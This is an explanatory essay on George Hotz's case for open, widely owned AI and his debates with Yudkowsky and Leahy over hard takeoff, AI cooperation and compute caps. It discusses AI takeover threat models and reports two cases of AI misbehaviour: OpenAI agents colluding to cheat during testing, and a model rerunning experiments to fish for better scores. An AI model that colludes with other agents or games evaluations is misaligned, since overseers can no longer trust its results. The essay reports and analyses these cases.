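# George Hotz's case for decentralized, open AI

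## Who is George Hotz, and what is his argument about AI?

George Hotz, who goes by geohot online, is an American programmer and entrepreneur. He made his name as a teenager by breaking the locks on consumer electronics, and later founded two companies, comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance equipment, and the tiny corp, which makes software and computers for running AI. Hotz thinks that as machines approach and pass human ability, people will be safer if a great many of them own and run powerful AI themselves. This view is unpopular among people who work on AI safety, many of whom want governments, or a few careful companies, to keep the most capable systems under close control. Hotz sees that kind of control as the main danger.

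### Career

In August 2007, at seventeen, Hotz removed the SIM lock that tied the iPhone to a single carrier, apparently the first person to do so. In January 2011 he published a private key for signing software for Sony's PlayStation 3, which let anyone's programs pass as approved by Sony. Sony sued, and settled that April on condition that he never hack its products again.

Hotz founded comma.ai in 2015. Its device, which drivers install in supported cars, keeps the car centered in its lane and checks that the driver's eyes stay on the road, according to *George Hotz*, a 2020 Lex Fridman Podcast interview. Fortune (2017) reported that the company was about to sell an earlier version for $999 in 2016 when the US road-safety regulator sent a letter threatening daily fines. Hotz scrapped the product. About a month later, comma.ai put its driving software, openpilot, on the code-sharing site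 GitHub along with plans for the hardware, and Fortune (2016) reported that the company was encouraging people to build their own kits. Hotz had responded to a safety objection by giving the technology to everyone, which is close to what he now recommends for AI.

The tiny corp started in November 2022. It develops tinygrad, free software that translates a neural network into instructions for a chip. Hotz wants tinygrad to work on any maker's chips so that nobody has to depend on Nvidia. The company also sells the tinybox, a computer for running and training models at home or in an office, and has taken pre-orders for a far larger machine at about $10 million (Phoronix, *Tiny Corp Begins Accepting Pre-Orders For Their $10M Exabox*). When geohot (2023) announced the company's first funding in *the tiny corp raised 5M*, he gave its goal as "to commoditize the petaflop", meaning to make a quadrillion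 calculations per second an ordinary, cheap good. He estimated the human brain at about 20 petaflops, which then cost about $1 million to buy or $100 an hour to rent.

### A reader of Yudkowsky

Hotz's interest in the dangers of AI is older than any of these projects. Writing as geohot (2026) in *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, he recalled finding a document by Eliezer Yudkowsky online at 15. It convinced him that machines would one day be better than he was at everything, which depressed him badly. He says he has had 22 years to make peace with the idea. Yudkowsky is one of the founding figures of research on AI's dangers. In the *Full Transcript* of their interview with him, the hosts of the Bankless podcast introduced him as a decision theorist, an AI researcher and the originator of the LessWrong community blog.

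Hotz still agrees with Yudkowsky's central forecast. His blog is titled *the singularity is nearer*, the singularity being the point at which machines outthink people and the future stops being predictable. But Hotz rejected Yudkowsky's later conclusion that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond any human, would almost surely kill everyone, so the world must stop anyone from building one. Hotz has said that he agrees with Yudkowsky up to the point of attacking data centers, a reference to Yudkowsky's proposal that states enforce a ban by military force if necessary.

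Yudkowsky's influence showed in the 2020 interview, when Hotz told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every year, a version of an old Yudkowsky joke. He then compared cryptography with nuclear missiles. In cryptography the defender wins, because scrambling a message is far easier than unscrambling it without the key, while with missiles the attacker wins, because it is easier to build a warhead that splits into a hundred smaller ones than to shoot down a hundred warheads. His later argument depends heavily on whether AI favors the defender or the attacker.

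### "a hope"

In October 2022, a month before he founded the tiny corp, Hotz published a short post titled "a hope". In it, geohot (2022) complained that AI safety had come to mean content filtering, such as an image generator refusing to draw a picture it classed as racist. He thought "real AI safety", the problem of not accidentally destroying the world with machines, got little attention by comparison. He thought any honest treatment of that problem would have to answer the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who held that people must destroy industrial technology. Hotz believed nobody had answered the manifesto, but he could not accept its conclusion.

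The hope depends on whether AI is limited by computing power or by data, since training a model takes both. Computing power goes to whoever can pay for the most of it, while data costs almost nothing to copy. Hotz wrote that if only computing power counts, the centralized powers have already won. If data is the limit, small owners have a chance, and he took some encouragement from a DeepMind paper suggesting that it is. Common Crawl, a public archive that he treated as the entire internet, came to 266 terabytes, and an individual could buy enough storage for it for around $5,000. If a $100,000 computer could ever train models that use all of that data efficiently, the risk of centralization would fall sharply.

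He admitted that this was not yet true. Training the largest models already cost millions, and he expected a coming video model to cost over $100 million. The tiny corp is trying to lower that cost by making computing power cheap.

### The 2023 interview

Hotz explained his position at length on the Lex Fridman Podcast a few weeks before the debates, and the show's *Transcript for George Hotz* is the best single record of what he believed at the time. His "central thesis about the world" was that things which centralize power are bad and things which decentralize it are good. He worried that if Nvidia's chips became ten times better than everyone else's, whoever could secure the supply would gain a large advantage, and he saw a real possibility that a government would nationalize the company. His objection to cloud computing was about "who owns the off switch".

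Fridman asked Hotz whether he agreed with Yudkowsky that AI will almost surely kill everyone. Hotz said yes, though perhaps for a different reason, then narrowed his answer to say that AI would end "everything we call society today" but the species would survive. He blamed people for the danger, expecting them to use AI to manipulate one another, in the worst case with entertainment that nobody can look away from. He dismissed the idea that a machine would independently rebel against its creator as "sci-fi B movie garbage", arguing that if a program writes viruses, somebody told it to. He also doubted that machines could outlast humans, since a robot cannot reproduce without a chip factory and most of an industrial civilization to support it.

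Fridman suggested that a language model makes violence easier for someone who has money and bad intentions but lacks the knowledge. Hotz replied that a person who cannot find out how to build a bomb without such help will not manage to get the materials. He also argued that keeping AI from people with bad intentions means giving intelligence only to good people, an idea he found horrifying because somebody would have to decide who the good people are.

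His alternative is to give AI to everybody. He argued that good people outnumber bad ones, so this is certain to give AI to more good people than bad. He thought giving it to a few was a poor gamble, because the outcome depends on who those few turn out to be. He had judged 95 percent of hackers to be good and 5 percent of people in business, though he acknowledged that this might be his own bias.

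A majority of good people is a protection only if they can stop or repair what the minority does, so it matters whether AI is more like cryptography or missiles. Hotz answered that AI can defend against AI, whereas a nuclear weapon is no defense against another nuclear weapon. If an intelligence agency sent a thousand bots to change his mind, a model on his own computer could recognize the campaign and filter it out, much as an ad blocker removes ads. This argument is plausible for persuasion, but it does not obviously extend to weapons or pathogens.

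Hotz said he would respect the position that nobody should have AI, just as he respects the position that nobody should have guns, but he had no respect for the idea that only trusted authorities should have AI. He didn't demand that companies publish their models, and he was fine with a company keeping a model closed because it is the product. But he was angry that OpenAI cited safety as a reason not to disclose even the size of GPT-4.

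### The two debates

Hotz defended this position in two debates in August 2023, each about ninety minutes long. On 3 August he debated Connor Leahy on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Leahy had co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that promotes open-source AI research, and by then ran Conjecture, an AI safety company. He shared much of Hotz's fear of misuse but thought that nobody yet knew how to control a superintelligence. On 15 August Hotz debated Yudkowsky, chiefly about whether AI could overtake humanity suddenly, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as moderator. The next day, in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), Hotz wrote that he was glad they had at least reached a factual disagreement over whether superintelligent AIs could find a way to cooperate when each stands to gain by cheating the other.

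### Terms

A trained AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers called weights. A model has *open weights* if its developer publishes them, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. *Local AI* is a model running on hardware its user owns, so that no company can refuse access to it, monitor its use or withdraw it. The two often go together, but a company can also rent out access to an open-weights model in its own data center, which gives the user no more control than a closed model would.

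*Alignment* means making an AI pursue its intended goals. Hotz's opponents usually take these to be goals that are safe for humanity, while Hotz takes them to be the goals of the AI's owner. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he worries about alignment between himself and the AI company, not between the company and its machines.

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist who doubted Yudkowsky's picture of the future, used three more terms in the essays they exchanged. *Recursive self-improvement*, which Hotz shortens to RSI, is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. A *hard takeoff* is a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI that happens too fast for anyone else to react. A *singleton* is a single AI, company or state with such an advantage that no rival can check it. A hard takeoff is one way to get a singleton, but a government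 that cornered the supply of chips might become one without a sudden jump.

The *prisoner's dilemma* is a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose two players get 3 points each if they cooperate and 1 each if they both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets 0. A player who betrays gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other betrays. Betrayal is the better choice either way, so both players betray and get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

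### The argument in five premises

Hotz has never listed the premises of his argument, so the five below are reconstructed from his posts and interviews. He describes his blog as a home for "poorly researched ideas", and its posts are opinion pieces, not worked-out papers.

1. There will be no hard takeoff. AI will pass human level, but gradually and in plain view. After the Yudkowsky debate geohot expected the rise of thinking machines to be "slow and predictable", like the earlier rise of machines that replaced muscle. In July 2026 geohot (2026), in *I love LLMs, I hate hype*, offered to bet everything he had against a sudden flash after which the world has changed. That November geohot was more worried about RSI, and put the chance of one party gaining a decisive advantage as unlikely but "not 0".

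2. Many competing AIs will check one another. Hotz told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the only way to end up "paper clipped" is to have one model that somebody tries to control for everyone. The phrase refers to a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything, people included, into paperclips. If everybody has an AI, each has something to defend themselves with. The AIs will also find it hard to combine against humanity, because each faces a prisoner's dilemma with the others.

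3. People with concentrated power are a greater danger than AI acting alone. Machines do what their owners tell them, and history is full of owners who wanted to dominate somebody. Hotz is afraid of a world in which everyone has powerful AI, but much less afraid of it than of one in which a small trusted group does.

4. Controls that governments or companies impose for safety concentrate power. Someone has to decide who may have the models and the chips, and Hotz expects the wrong people to end up in that position. By November 2026 geohot would have welcomed a pause in AI development if one could happen by magic, but feared that any real one would centralize power. He also suspects the motives of companies that oppose open models: geohot traced their arguments to a fear of commodification, in which AI becomes a cheap, interchangeable good and its sellers lose their profits.

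5. Open weights and affordable hardware can keep capability spread out. In 2023 geohot wanted everyone to own an AI, for training as well as for everyday use, with chips from 50 companies competing to drive the price to zero. By late 2026 he was running Kimi K3.1, a Chinese open-weights model, on his own machines, and geohot thanked the laboratories that keep publishing such models. He had not asked companies for their weights in 2023, but his hopes for local AI now depend on some of them continuing to give the weights away.

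The second premise depends on the first, because rivals cannot check an AI that has surpassed them all within days. It also depends on the fifth, because there must be rivals of comparable strength. A critic can therefore share Hotz's fear of concentrated power, as Leahy largely does, and still reject his remedy by denying that the change will be slow or that competing AIs would leave room for people.

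## Why did Hotz doubt a sudden AI takeover, and how did Yudkowsky answer?

Five days before he debated Yudkowsky on 15 August 2023, Hotz published a blog post titled "There is no hard takeoff", and he came to the debate intending to argue the same point. He began by conceding that recursive self-improvement is possible and that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, including one that is terrible for people. But he did not believe that an intelligence could improve itself explosively inside a server farm and then kill everyone with microscopic diamond robots, one of Yudkowsky's stock examples. He called this an extraordinary claim and asked for extraordinary evidence.

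### Does the speed matter?

Yudkowsky answered that his argument did not depend on an intelligence explosion. If machines end up far enough ahead of people, people lose, no matter how long that takes. He compared human minds to planets. Some AIs are moons, which may help us, but others will be suns, and no number of planets and moons outweighs a sun. Hotz brought up the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a crowd of internet users who voted on each move, and said the crowd would have won with more practice. Yudkowsky replied that no group of people, however long they practiced, could beat the chess program Stockfish 15. If he is right, many weak AIs would not restrain a much stronger one.

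Hotz kept returning to timing. He said politicians would reasonably ask whether superintelligence was one, ten or a thousand years away before acting, and that a slow approach would give people time to solve alignment. Yudkowsky thought the endpoint was much easier to predict than the date. He also laughed at the idea that there would be enough time, because he had seen the people working on alignment and did not expect them to solve it. Hotz said there would be no superintelligence within ten years, though he allowed that AI might surpass humans at every task in that time and said that fifty years would not surprise him either. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a viewer's critique, agreed with Hotz that timing matters but accused him of arguing from ignorance by assuming that superintelligence was decades away because nobody knows the date.

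Yudkowsky conceded only that his conclusion did not depend on a sudden takeoff, but Hotz repeatedly took him to have conceded that there would not be one. Speed matters more to Hotz's argument than to Yudkowsky's, because slow progress makes rival AIs more likely to keep pace with one another, though it does not help people keep pace with the AIs.

They also disagreed about why an AI would attack humans. Hotz expected it to take easier material first, such as Jupiter, and said he would fight back with his own AI and other people. Yudkowsky expected an early attack on humans, because they could build a competing superintelligence. When Patel asked why the machines would not come back for humans after using up the other planets, Hotz said this would take so long that it was a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky said exponential growth would not leave that much time. Hotz won a smaller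 point, that it would be hard to kill literally everyone with a pathogen.

### Sixteen doublings

The next day Hotz put numbers on his view that the change would be slow. He estimated that all the world's machines could do 2 zettaflops (2 × 10²¹ calculations per second) and all its humans 160,000, based on 8 billion people at his usual 20 petaflops per brain. Machine computing power would have to grow 80,000-fold to catch up, or about 16 doublings. Chipmakers were adding about 0.5 zettaflops a year, a quarter of the existing stock, so he assumed one doubling every four years. At that rate, 16 doublings would take 64 years, though he did not do that multiplication himself.

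Hotz then turned to the economy, which doubles every 23 years at 3 percent growth. Machines multiply about ten times faster than the human population ever has, so if they gradually take over the work, the economy might double about every two years. He thought people could live with that and enjoy it, but that doubling every day would be scary.

The estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. It falls from 64 years to 16 if computing power doubles every year. It also assumes that people and machines use their calculations equally well, which Hotz acknowledged by calling the comparison "a wash". In the debate, Yudkowsky had accepted that humans had the larger total but said it was misleading because people are so bad at combining their thinking. The estimate's greatest weakness is that it leaves out better software. A program that does the same work with a thousandth of the computation is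 equivalent to ten doublings of computing power without any new chips.

### How efficient is the brain?

Hotz's other quantitative argument was that the brain is already close to the physical limit of energy efficiency. He wrote that evolution optimized heavily for efficiency, while silicon is still 10 to 10,000 times short of the limit and will reach it soon. If he is right, a machine can never do much more thinking per watt than a person does.

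The limit in question comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed that erasing one bit of information costs at least kT ln 2 joules of energy. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the minimum is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

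We can't judge the brain's efficiency from that number without knowing how much useful work the brain does. Landauer's limit applies to erased bits, not computer operations, so we also have to assume how many bits each operation must erase. In the debate, Hotz put the brain at about 10¹⁶ operations per second. At 20 watts, each operation then uses enough energy to erase about 670,000 bits at the limit. If an operation needs to erase one bit, the brain uses nearly six orders of magnitude more energy than the limit, which is what Yudkowsky estimated. If it needs to erase 64 bits, the size of a standard high-precision number, the gap is about four orders of magnitude.

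A commenter on LessWrong calculated four orders of magnitude and said Hotz's figure of one was wrong. By this arithmetic, Hotz's figure requires each operation to erase about 67,000 bits. The commenter also thought 10¹⁶ operations was ten to a hundred times too high, and a lower figure would widen the gap. Another commenter objected that nerve signals are much slower than electricity, and got the reply that Landauer's limit concerns energy, not speed. That is correct, but it doesn't help Hotz much, because a machine no more efficient than a brain could still think far faster.

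Hotz has a point, since one bit per operation is surely too strict a standard. Real circuits discard many intermediate bits during a multiplication, and a brain also has to move signals around and cope with noise. But his conclusion would not follow even if the brain were exactly at the limit. A 100-megawatt data center uses as much power as five million brains. Hotz himself wrote that evolution could have made bigger brains but did not, because the extra power was a bad trade in our ancestors' environment, whereas a company with its own power station can choose to use more power.

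### Could superhuman AIs work together?

About an hour and 24 minutes into the debate, Hotz said they had found the crux. Yudkowsky expected superhuman AIs to cooperate and leave people out. He thought sufficiently intelligent minds do not fight wars of attrition, because war destroys things they could have divided by agreement. Hotz thought no such agreement could hold. He expected the AIs to betray one another constantly, for all time, and he was happy about that.

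Hotz's reason was the prisoner's dilemma. Two AIs might be able to take something valuable from humanity and share it, but with the same payoffs as before, each does better by betraying the other, so they end up with 1 point each instead of 3. After the debate, Hotz was "99% sure" that two complex systems in the real world, with limited time, could not escape the dilemma.

He specified a game that the players play only once. If they expect to play again, cooperation can be the better choice. Suppose each AI cooperates until the other betrays it and then betrays forever, and let p be the chance of another round after each one. Cooperating earns 3/(1 − p) points on average. Betraying earns 5 + p/(1 − p), because the betrayer gets 5 points once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating scores at least as well whenever p is one half or more. Two AIs that expect to deal with each other for a long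 time can therefore cooperate without any special cleverness, as people do. This stops working when a single betrayal can destroy the victim, as it might in a final struggle for control of the world, because the victim can't retaliate.

### Programs that read each other's code

Even the one-round game has a solution if the players are computer programs and each can read the other's code before it moves. The simplest such program cooperates with an exact copy of itself and betrays everything else. Two copies get 3 points each, and nobody can exploit them. But the program also betrays a partner whose code differs by only one character.

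*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2014 paper that Yudkowsky co-wrote, describes a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it betrays. A result in logic called Löb's theorem lets two FairBots cooperate instead of getting stuck, each waiting for the other. The theorem is that, for any statement X, a formal system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X itself.

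Let X be "both FairBots cooperate". Suppose X is provable. Then each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and X is true. The proof system can formalize this reasoning, so it can prove that if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove X, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

FairBot misses out on points by cooperating with programs that would have cooperated anyway. The paper's PrudentBot also checks that the other program would betray a program that always betrays. If it can't prove that, it betrays the other program and takes the 5 points. The table shows each program's score in one round.

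| Program | Against its own copy | Against a program that always betrays | Against a program that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always betrays | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Cooperates only with exact copies | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 5 |

PrudentBot and FairBot also cooperate with each other, though their code is different. These programs are assumed to be able to search for proofs without limit, which no real computer can do. Andrew Critch removed that assumption in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), where the programs search only for proofs up to a fixed length and still cooperate if that length is great enough.

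Hotz knew about the 2014 result but did not think it applied. It concerns what the paper calls modal agents, programs whose choices depend only on what they can prove about one another. Hotz argued that real AIs will remain "inscrutable weight matrices", about which nobody can prove much. He also said that the last thing he would do in a negotiation is give the other side his source code.

Some LessWrong readers proposed an answer to both objections. An AI could keep its own workings secret and send a short, readable program to negotiate for it, much as a contract can bind two companies whose directors cannot read each other's minds. The two programs would meet in a sealed environment that reveals only the verdict. This leaves open why either AI would obey the verdict. It also leaves open how either could know that the code it reads is the code the other is running, since an AI could display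 an honest program while running a treacherous one.

Programmers call this the problem of trusting trust. One partial remedy is a phone's security chip, which can certify the phone's software using keys that the rest of the phone cannot read. Another, proposed by a reader, is a timed puzzle that takes 10 seconds on a genuine chip and at least 20 in the fastest known simulation, so an answer after 10.5 seconds suggests the chip is genuine. Each remedy relies on something a cheat might have tampered with, such as the factory that made the chip, or on the cheat not having faster hardware than anyone knows about.

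Hotz is right that the proofs do not show how two hostile neural networks could come to trust each other, but his 99 percent still seems too high. The AIs would have strong reasons to look for a method and, by assumption, would be better than we are at finding one. They also would not need certainty, just as people make treaties that hold for decades without proving anything about each other's brains.

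In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents reportedly communicated and cheated together while the company was testing them. Garicano (2026), in *OpenAI Thought It Was Testing Agents. It Had Founded an Organization*, compared them to exam candidates who were all copies of one model. The incident is evidence that AIs can coordinate without being asked to, but it does not settle the argument with Hotz. Copies share weights and training, so each can predict what the others will do from what it would do itself, and if they have the same goal, they have no reason to betray each other. Rival AIs with different makers and goals have neither advantage. The incident should still worry Hotz, because he needs AIs to act as independent checks, and if millions of people run the same popular model, their AIs may all have the same tendencies.

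### Would a war between AIs protect people?

Patel asked Hotz why any of this would save us, even if he was right. Hotz answered, roughly, that nature still exists alongside humans, and that the AIs might like having us around. Yudkowsky had compared schemes for playing superintelligences against each other to perpetual motion machines. An inventor can add gears until nobody can spot the mistake, but no arrangement of gears produces energy from nothing. Likewise, he does not think any arrangement of AIs will let people live and be free if none of the AIs wants that.

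Hotz needs some of the AIs to be on our side, which is why he wants everybody to own one. But the AI in his basement can defend him only if it is loyal to him, and this is in tension with what he said about alignment. He argued in the debate that if AIs could guarantee their behavior to one another, somebody would have solved alignment, and he suspected that alignment has no solution. He could reply that an owner has a much easier job than a rival, since the owner can inspect the machine, retrain it or unplug it. That is reasonable for the models he runs today, but it becomes less reasonable as the model gets better than its owner at understanding what the owner is inspecting.

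### The three-month chip

By July 2026 Hotz was resting his case mostly on the physical world. *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) attacked a published scenario of AI's future. In it, Hotz said he had believed in a hard takeoff until he "actually tried to do things". Comma.ai, the company he founded, ships a product about as complicated as a cell phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, a part fails after 20 minutes, or a chip warps in the oven that solders it to the board. The scenario pictured a data center in the ocean, and Hotz asked whether anyone had considered the barnacles. He also argued that greater intelligence wouldn't speed up the boats that take three weeks to carry cheap freight from China. A chip takes three months to make, and he wrote that "humans are barely in the loop", so replacing them would save hardly any time.

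This is his best argument against a takeoff measured in days, at least for anything that needs new hardware. It is weaker against one measured in years, because a three-month wait delays the first improved chip, but a factory can have thousands of wafers in progress at once. The wait also doesn't limit what better software can do with existing chips. Yudkowsky's argument in 2023 never depended on the gap opening quickly.

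The following day Hotz offered to bet everything he had against a sudden change. The offer shows less confidence than it seems to, because nobody would be able to collect if he lost. In the same post he softened his claim from May that models couldn't program. He said he now got "some boost" from them, though he still called software written entirely by AI "slop".

### AI research in autumn 2026

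By then, people could test what Hotz and Yudkowsky had argued about in the abstract. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training method. Epoch gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of GPU time but no internet access. It then compared their results with a method people had recently invented, which neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes.

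Neither model came close to matching the human method's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol got 35 percent of it, but this fell to 15 percent after Epoch corrected for how much Sol's method slowed training. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5 got no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably memorized the human paper did better but still did not match it, which suggests that carrying out an idea is a bottleneck as well as coming up with one.

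In October 2026 AI could not do the whole job of an AI researcher, at least on this task, and Hotz was right that self-improvement had not exploded. But Owen and Bye called progress exceptionally fast and said that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The next month, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for the testing organization METR that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and getting harder to measure. A single failed test offers little reassurance if the next generation of models might pass it.

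Several people brought their forecasts forward that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had long argued against Yudkowsky that takeoff would be more gradual, now thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, said he expected superintelligence by 2030, after arguing for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. One of Patel's readers, who uses AI at work every day, objected that he saw no sign of this.

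### "In retrospect, that was dumb"

Hotz also changed his view, but only partly. *My Empire of Dirt* (geohot, 17 November 2026) described a future after recursive self-improvement in which agents work with other agents and everyone else is out of the loop. He called this Anthropic's ideology and admitted that it might win. In 2023 he had expected AIs to betray each other forever, but the two views are compatible if all the agents answer to one owner, which is part of what frightens him about a singleton. He was still "99% sure" that no magical overnight change was coming, and he thought the takeoff would be too slow to prevent a third world war.

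Thirteen days later geohot reported that models had begun to beat him at parts of his job. He had given several of them the first assignment from a university course on compilers. Only OpenAI's Astra 6.2 passed every hidden test, and it used a third as much code as the others. Google's Gemini Neon was better than he was at writing GPU kernels, the small programs that each do one step of a calculation on a graphics chip. He had always imagined that tinygrad would find the best kernels with a powerful search of its own, but it turned out that the search "was just an LLM". He also had Anthropic's Fable 5.2 direct other models in building a server, which performed better than anything he could have written in a reasonable time.

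Earlier in the year he had expected progress to level off. He had reasoned that models learn from human writing, most of which is mediocre, so the models would be mediocre too. He later said, "In retrospect, that was dumb." He now thought developers would fix the environments where models learn by trial and error. He also thought models could learn from much less data, since a brain needs so little.

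He took AI safety more seriously as a result. Most existing software wastes a lot of computing power, and he described what "God tier software" could do with today's hardware as a powder keg. This weakens two of his earlier arguments, because such software would need neither 64 years of chipmaking nor a three-month wait at the factory. He still thought it unlikely that anyone would gain a decisive advantage, but "not 0". In 2023 he had told Yudkowsky that AI might take fifty years to pass humans at everything. Now, if all went well, he expected to have a model on his own machines that was "clearly smarter than me in a year or two".

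## Is concentrated power a greater danger than uncontrolled AI?

Hotz opened his debate with Leahy by agreeing that humanity was in serious trouble. He said that people are about as intelligent as they were in 1980, while computers have improved enormously and will keep improving until they surpass us. He said politics might change the speed of this progress, but only a catastrophe such as nuclear war would stop it. He thought people could still decide who would hold the new power.

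Hotz said he feared one person or a small group having a superintelligence when he did not, though he was not afraid to live among superintelligences. He compared the danger to a chicken farm, where one man rules thousands of chickens because he is more intelligent than they are. Size does not explain the farmer's power, since another man rules cows much larger than himself. Without a superintelligence of his own, Hotz said, he would be in the chickens' position. He again treated alignment as a political problem, because he considers his own computer to be on his side, but not Google or OpenAI.

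Leahy agreed with much of this. He thought a superintelligence under a sadist's control would be worse than one that turned everyone into paperclips, because extreme suffering almost always requires somebody who wants it. But he didn't expect anyone to control a superintelligence. Unless researchers first solved a hard technical problem, he expected superintelligences to fight or cooperate with one another and ignore humans. They would have as little use for humans as people had for horses once they had cars. Leahy thought capable people could solve the problem if they had about ten years.

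### Does peace depend on force?

Leahy was the more optimistic of the two about human cooperation, which he described as a technology that people invent and improve. He said that two male chimpanzees from rival bands will probably fight if they meet, whereas in a video he had recently watched, a man screamed in a politician's face in a parliament and nobody threw a punch. He thought people could build institutions for AI in which everyone had a reason to cooperate.

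Hotz thought nobody threw a punch because the state had terrified everyone. He said that a chimpanzee in a fight at least has a chance, while he has none against the FBI. He proposed what he called individual sovereignty, in which people can produce their own food, water, electricity and health care off the grid. He wanted it to take many people acting together to overpower one person, though he did not want anyone to be invulnerable.

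Leahy asked whether the typical person is more afraid in America or in Somalia, which he described as having no government. Hotz admitted that Americans are less afraid, but said that in Somalia "you have a chance". He explained why he lived in America by comparing himself to a tiger that would rather eat chopped meat in a zoo than hunt, and said he was not strong enough to refuse the meat. He added that he had a better chance in America of building the spaceship he would like to leave Earth in.

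Hotz's weakness for comfort looks inconsistent with his argument but does not refute it, because he thinks comfort leads people to give up their freedom. Somalia is a bad example because, where its government is weak, clans and the armed group al-Shabaab make rules and collect taxes. Most Somalis outside the state's reach therefore still live under local rulers. Distributing power more widely could also leave people elsewhere under local rulers.

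Leahy then asked whether tigers who disliked the wild could agree to build a zoo together. Hotz said they could, "but that's not where zoos come from". Leahy conceded that many good things about modern states are side effects of raising armies, and Hotz conceded that governments do solve some problems to everyone's benefit. They disagreed about how often that happens and whether it could happen with AI.

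### Capping computing power

Leahy wanted a temporary limit on the computation used to train any model, set near the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4. He thought existing methods were so crude that a better program might be dangerous on the same hardware. With everyone's life at stake, he thought it was worth waiting a few years to understand more. Hotz replied that Leahy was treating a world without new AI as safe, when it already had enough nuclear weapons to destroy itself. He compared this to blaming comma.ai's device for one accident when drivers without it would have had five.

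Hotz did not reject all limits. He said he would worry when somebody could repeat all the computation of human civilization in 24 hours. He would also worry more about a model as good as GPT-4 if it had learned from simple rules, as game-playing programs do, instead of from human writing. Developers have since moved partly in that direction by training models through trial and error.

Hotz proposed capping any organization's share of the world's computing power, perhaps at 20 percent. He did not want anyone to reach 51 percent, by analogy with the "51 percent attack" in cryptocurrency, in which someone who controls most of a network's computing power can rewrite its records. Leahy called the cap sensible if everyone has similar software, but he thought some companies were far ahead. Hotz suggested making those companies publish their software, which went further than what he had told Lex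 Fridman a few weeks earlier.

Hotz's cap would keep any one organization from outgrowing everyone else, but the amount of computing power each could own would rise with the world's total. By the estimates he published after the Yudkowsky debate, a 20 percent share was equivalent to about 20,000 human brains, and it would grow to 40,000 if the world's computing power doubled. Leahy's cap would keep every project below a fixed size, though nobody knew what size was dangerous.

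Hotz's cap also needs an enforcer. To find out whether a company owns 20 percent of the world's computing power, the enforcer has to know how much everyone else owns, in every country, and it needs the authority to make the company give some up. Enforcing this cap would take at least as much surveillance as enforcing Leahy's, and Hotz did not say who should do it.

### When one attacker is enough

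Hotz expected a thousand inconsistent AIs to pull society in every direction, so that none of them got its way. If liberals decided to turn people into paperclips, he said, conservatives would come out strongly against it. In his best argument, Leahy questioned why more actors with more energy, fighting over more things, would make an unstable world safer. Hotz answered that the world had become too stable, with only about two and a half truly sovereign countries.

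Leahy asked Hotz to suppose that anyone could use pliers and duct tape to build a device that would destroy the universe. Hotz said we would be dead no matter what. Leahy thought we might survive if enough people agreed not to build it and could make the agreement hold. Hotz doubted this could work in a group too large for everyone to know one another, except under a tyranny so complete that he would rather die.

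Suppose each owner of a weapon that nobody can block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it each year. The chance that someone uses it within ten years is about 3 percent with three owners (1 − 0.999³⁰) and about 63 percent with 100 owners (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Even if good people outnumber bad ones, 99 peaceful owners can't undo what the hundredth has done. If the weapon can be blocked, having more owners may be safer, since a would-be tyrant has to defeat them all.

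A balance of power among millions of AI owners would require them to notice an attack, agree on who is responsible and act together against the attacker. Nuclear powers use hotlines, treaties and inspections for this, and AI owners would need something similar, so Hotz's proposal depends on the coordination he distrusts. He also said at the start that it was unclear whether AI favors the attacker or the defender, and he later accepted that humanity will eventually discover a doomsday device and that AI will bring the date forward. Given those admissions, it is hard to see how he could be confident that distributing AI widely is safer.

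Hotz said that if he and Leahy found a vastly better algorithm in a basement, he would post it on GitHub, because otherwise federal agents would take it and the worst people would have it. He accepted that posting it would also give it to people who want humanity to die. He compared this to the encrypted messaging app Signal, which he thinks is a huge good even though terrorists use it too.

Leahy asked who was more likely to kill everyone, the government or a death cult with the same AI. Hotz chose the government. He had pointed out earlier that federal agents have killed far more people than serial killers have, and he thought that killing everyone would take malice and a lot of effort. Leahy replied that he would be surprised to find officials who wanted to end the species. Leahy seems to me to have the better argument about extinction, since a government's record of killing its enemies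 is not evidence that it wants to kill its own taxpayers. But governments' record does support Hotz's argument about oppression.

They also disagreed about which outcome is worst. Hotz said that a world government keeping everyone in artificial bliss would be worse than a war in which everyone dies. Better estimates of the risks would not change his mind about that.

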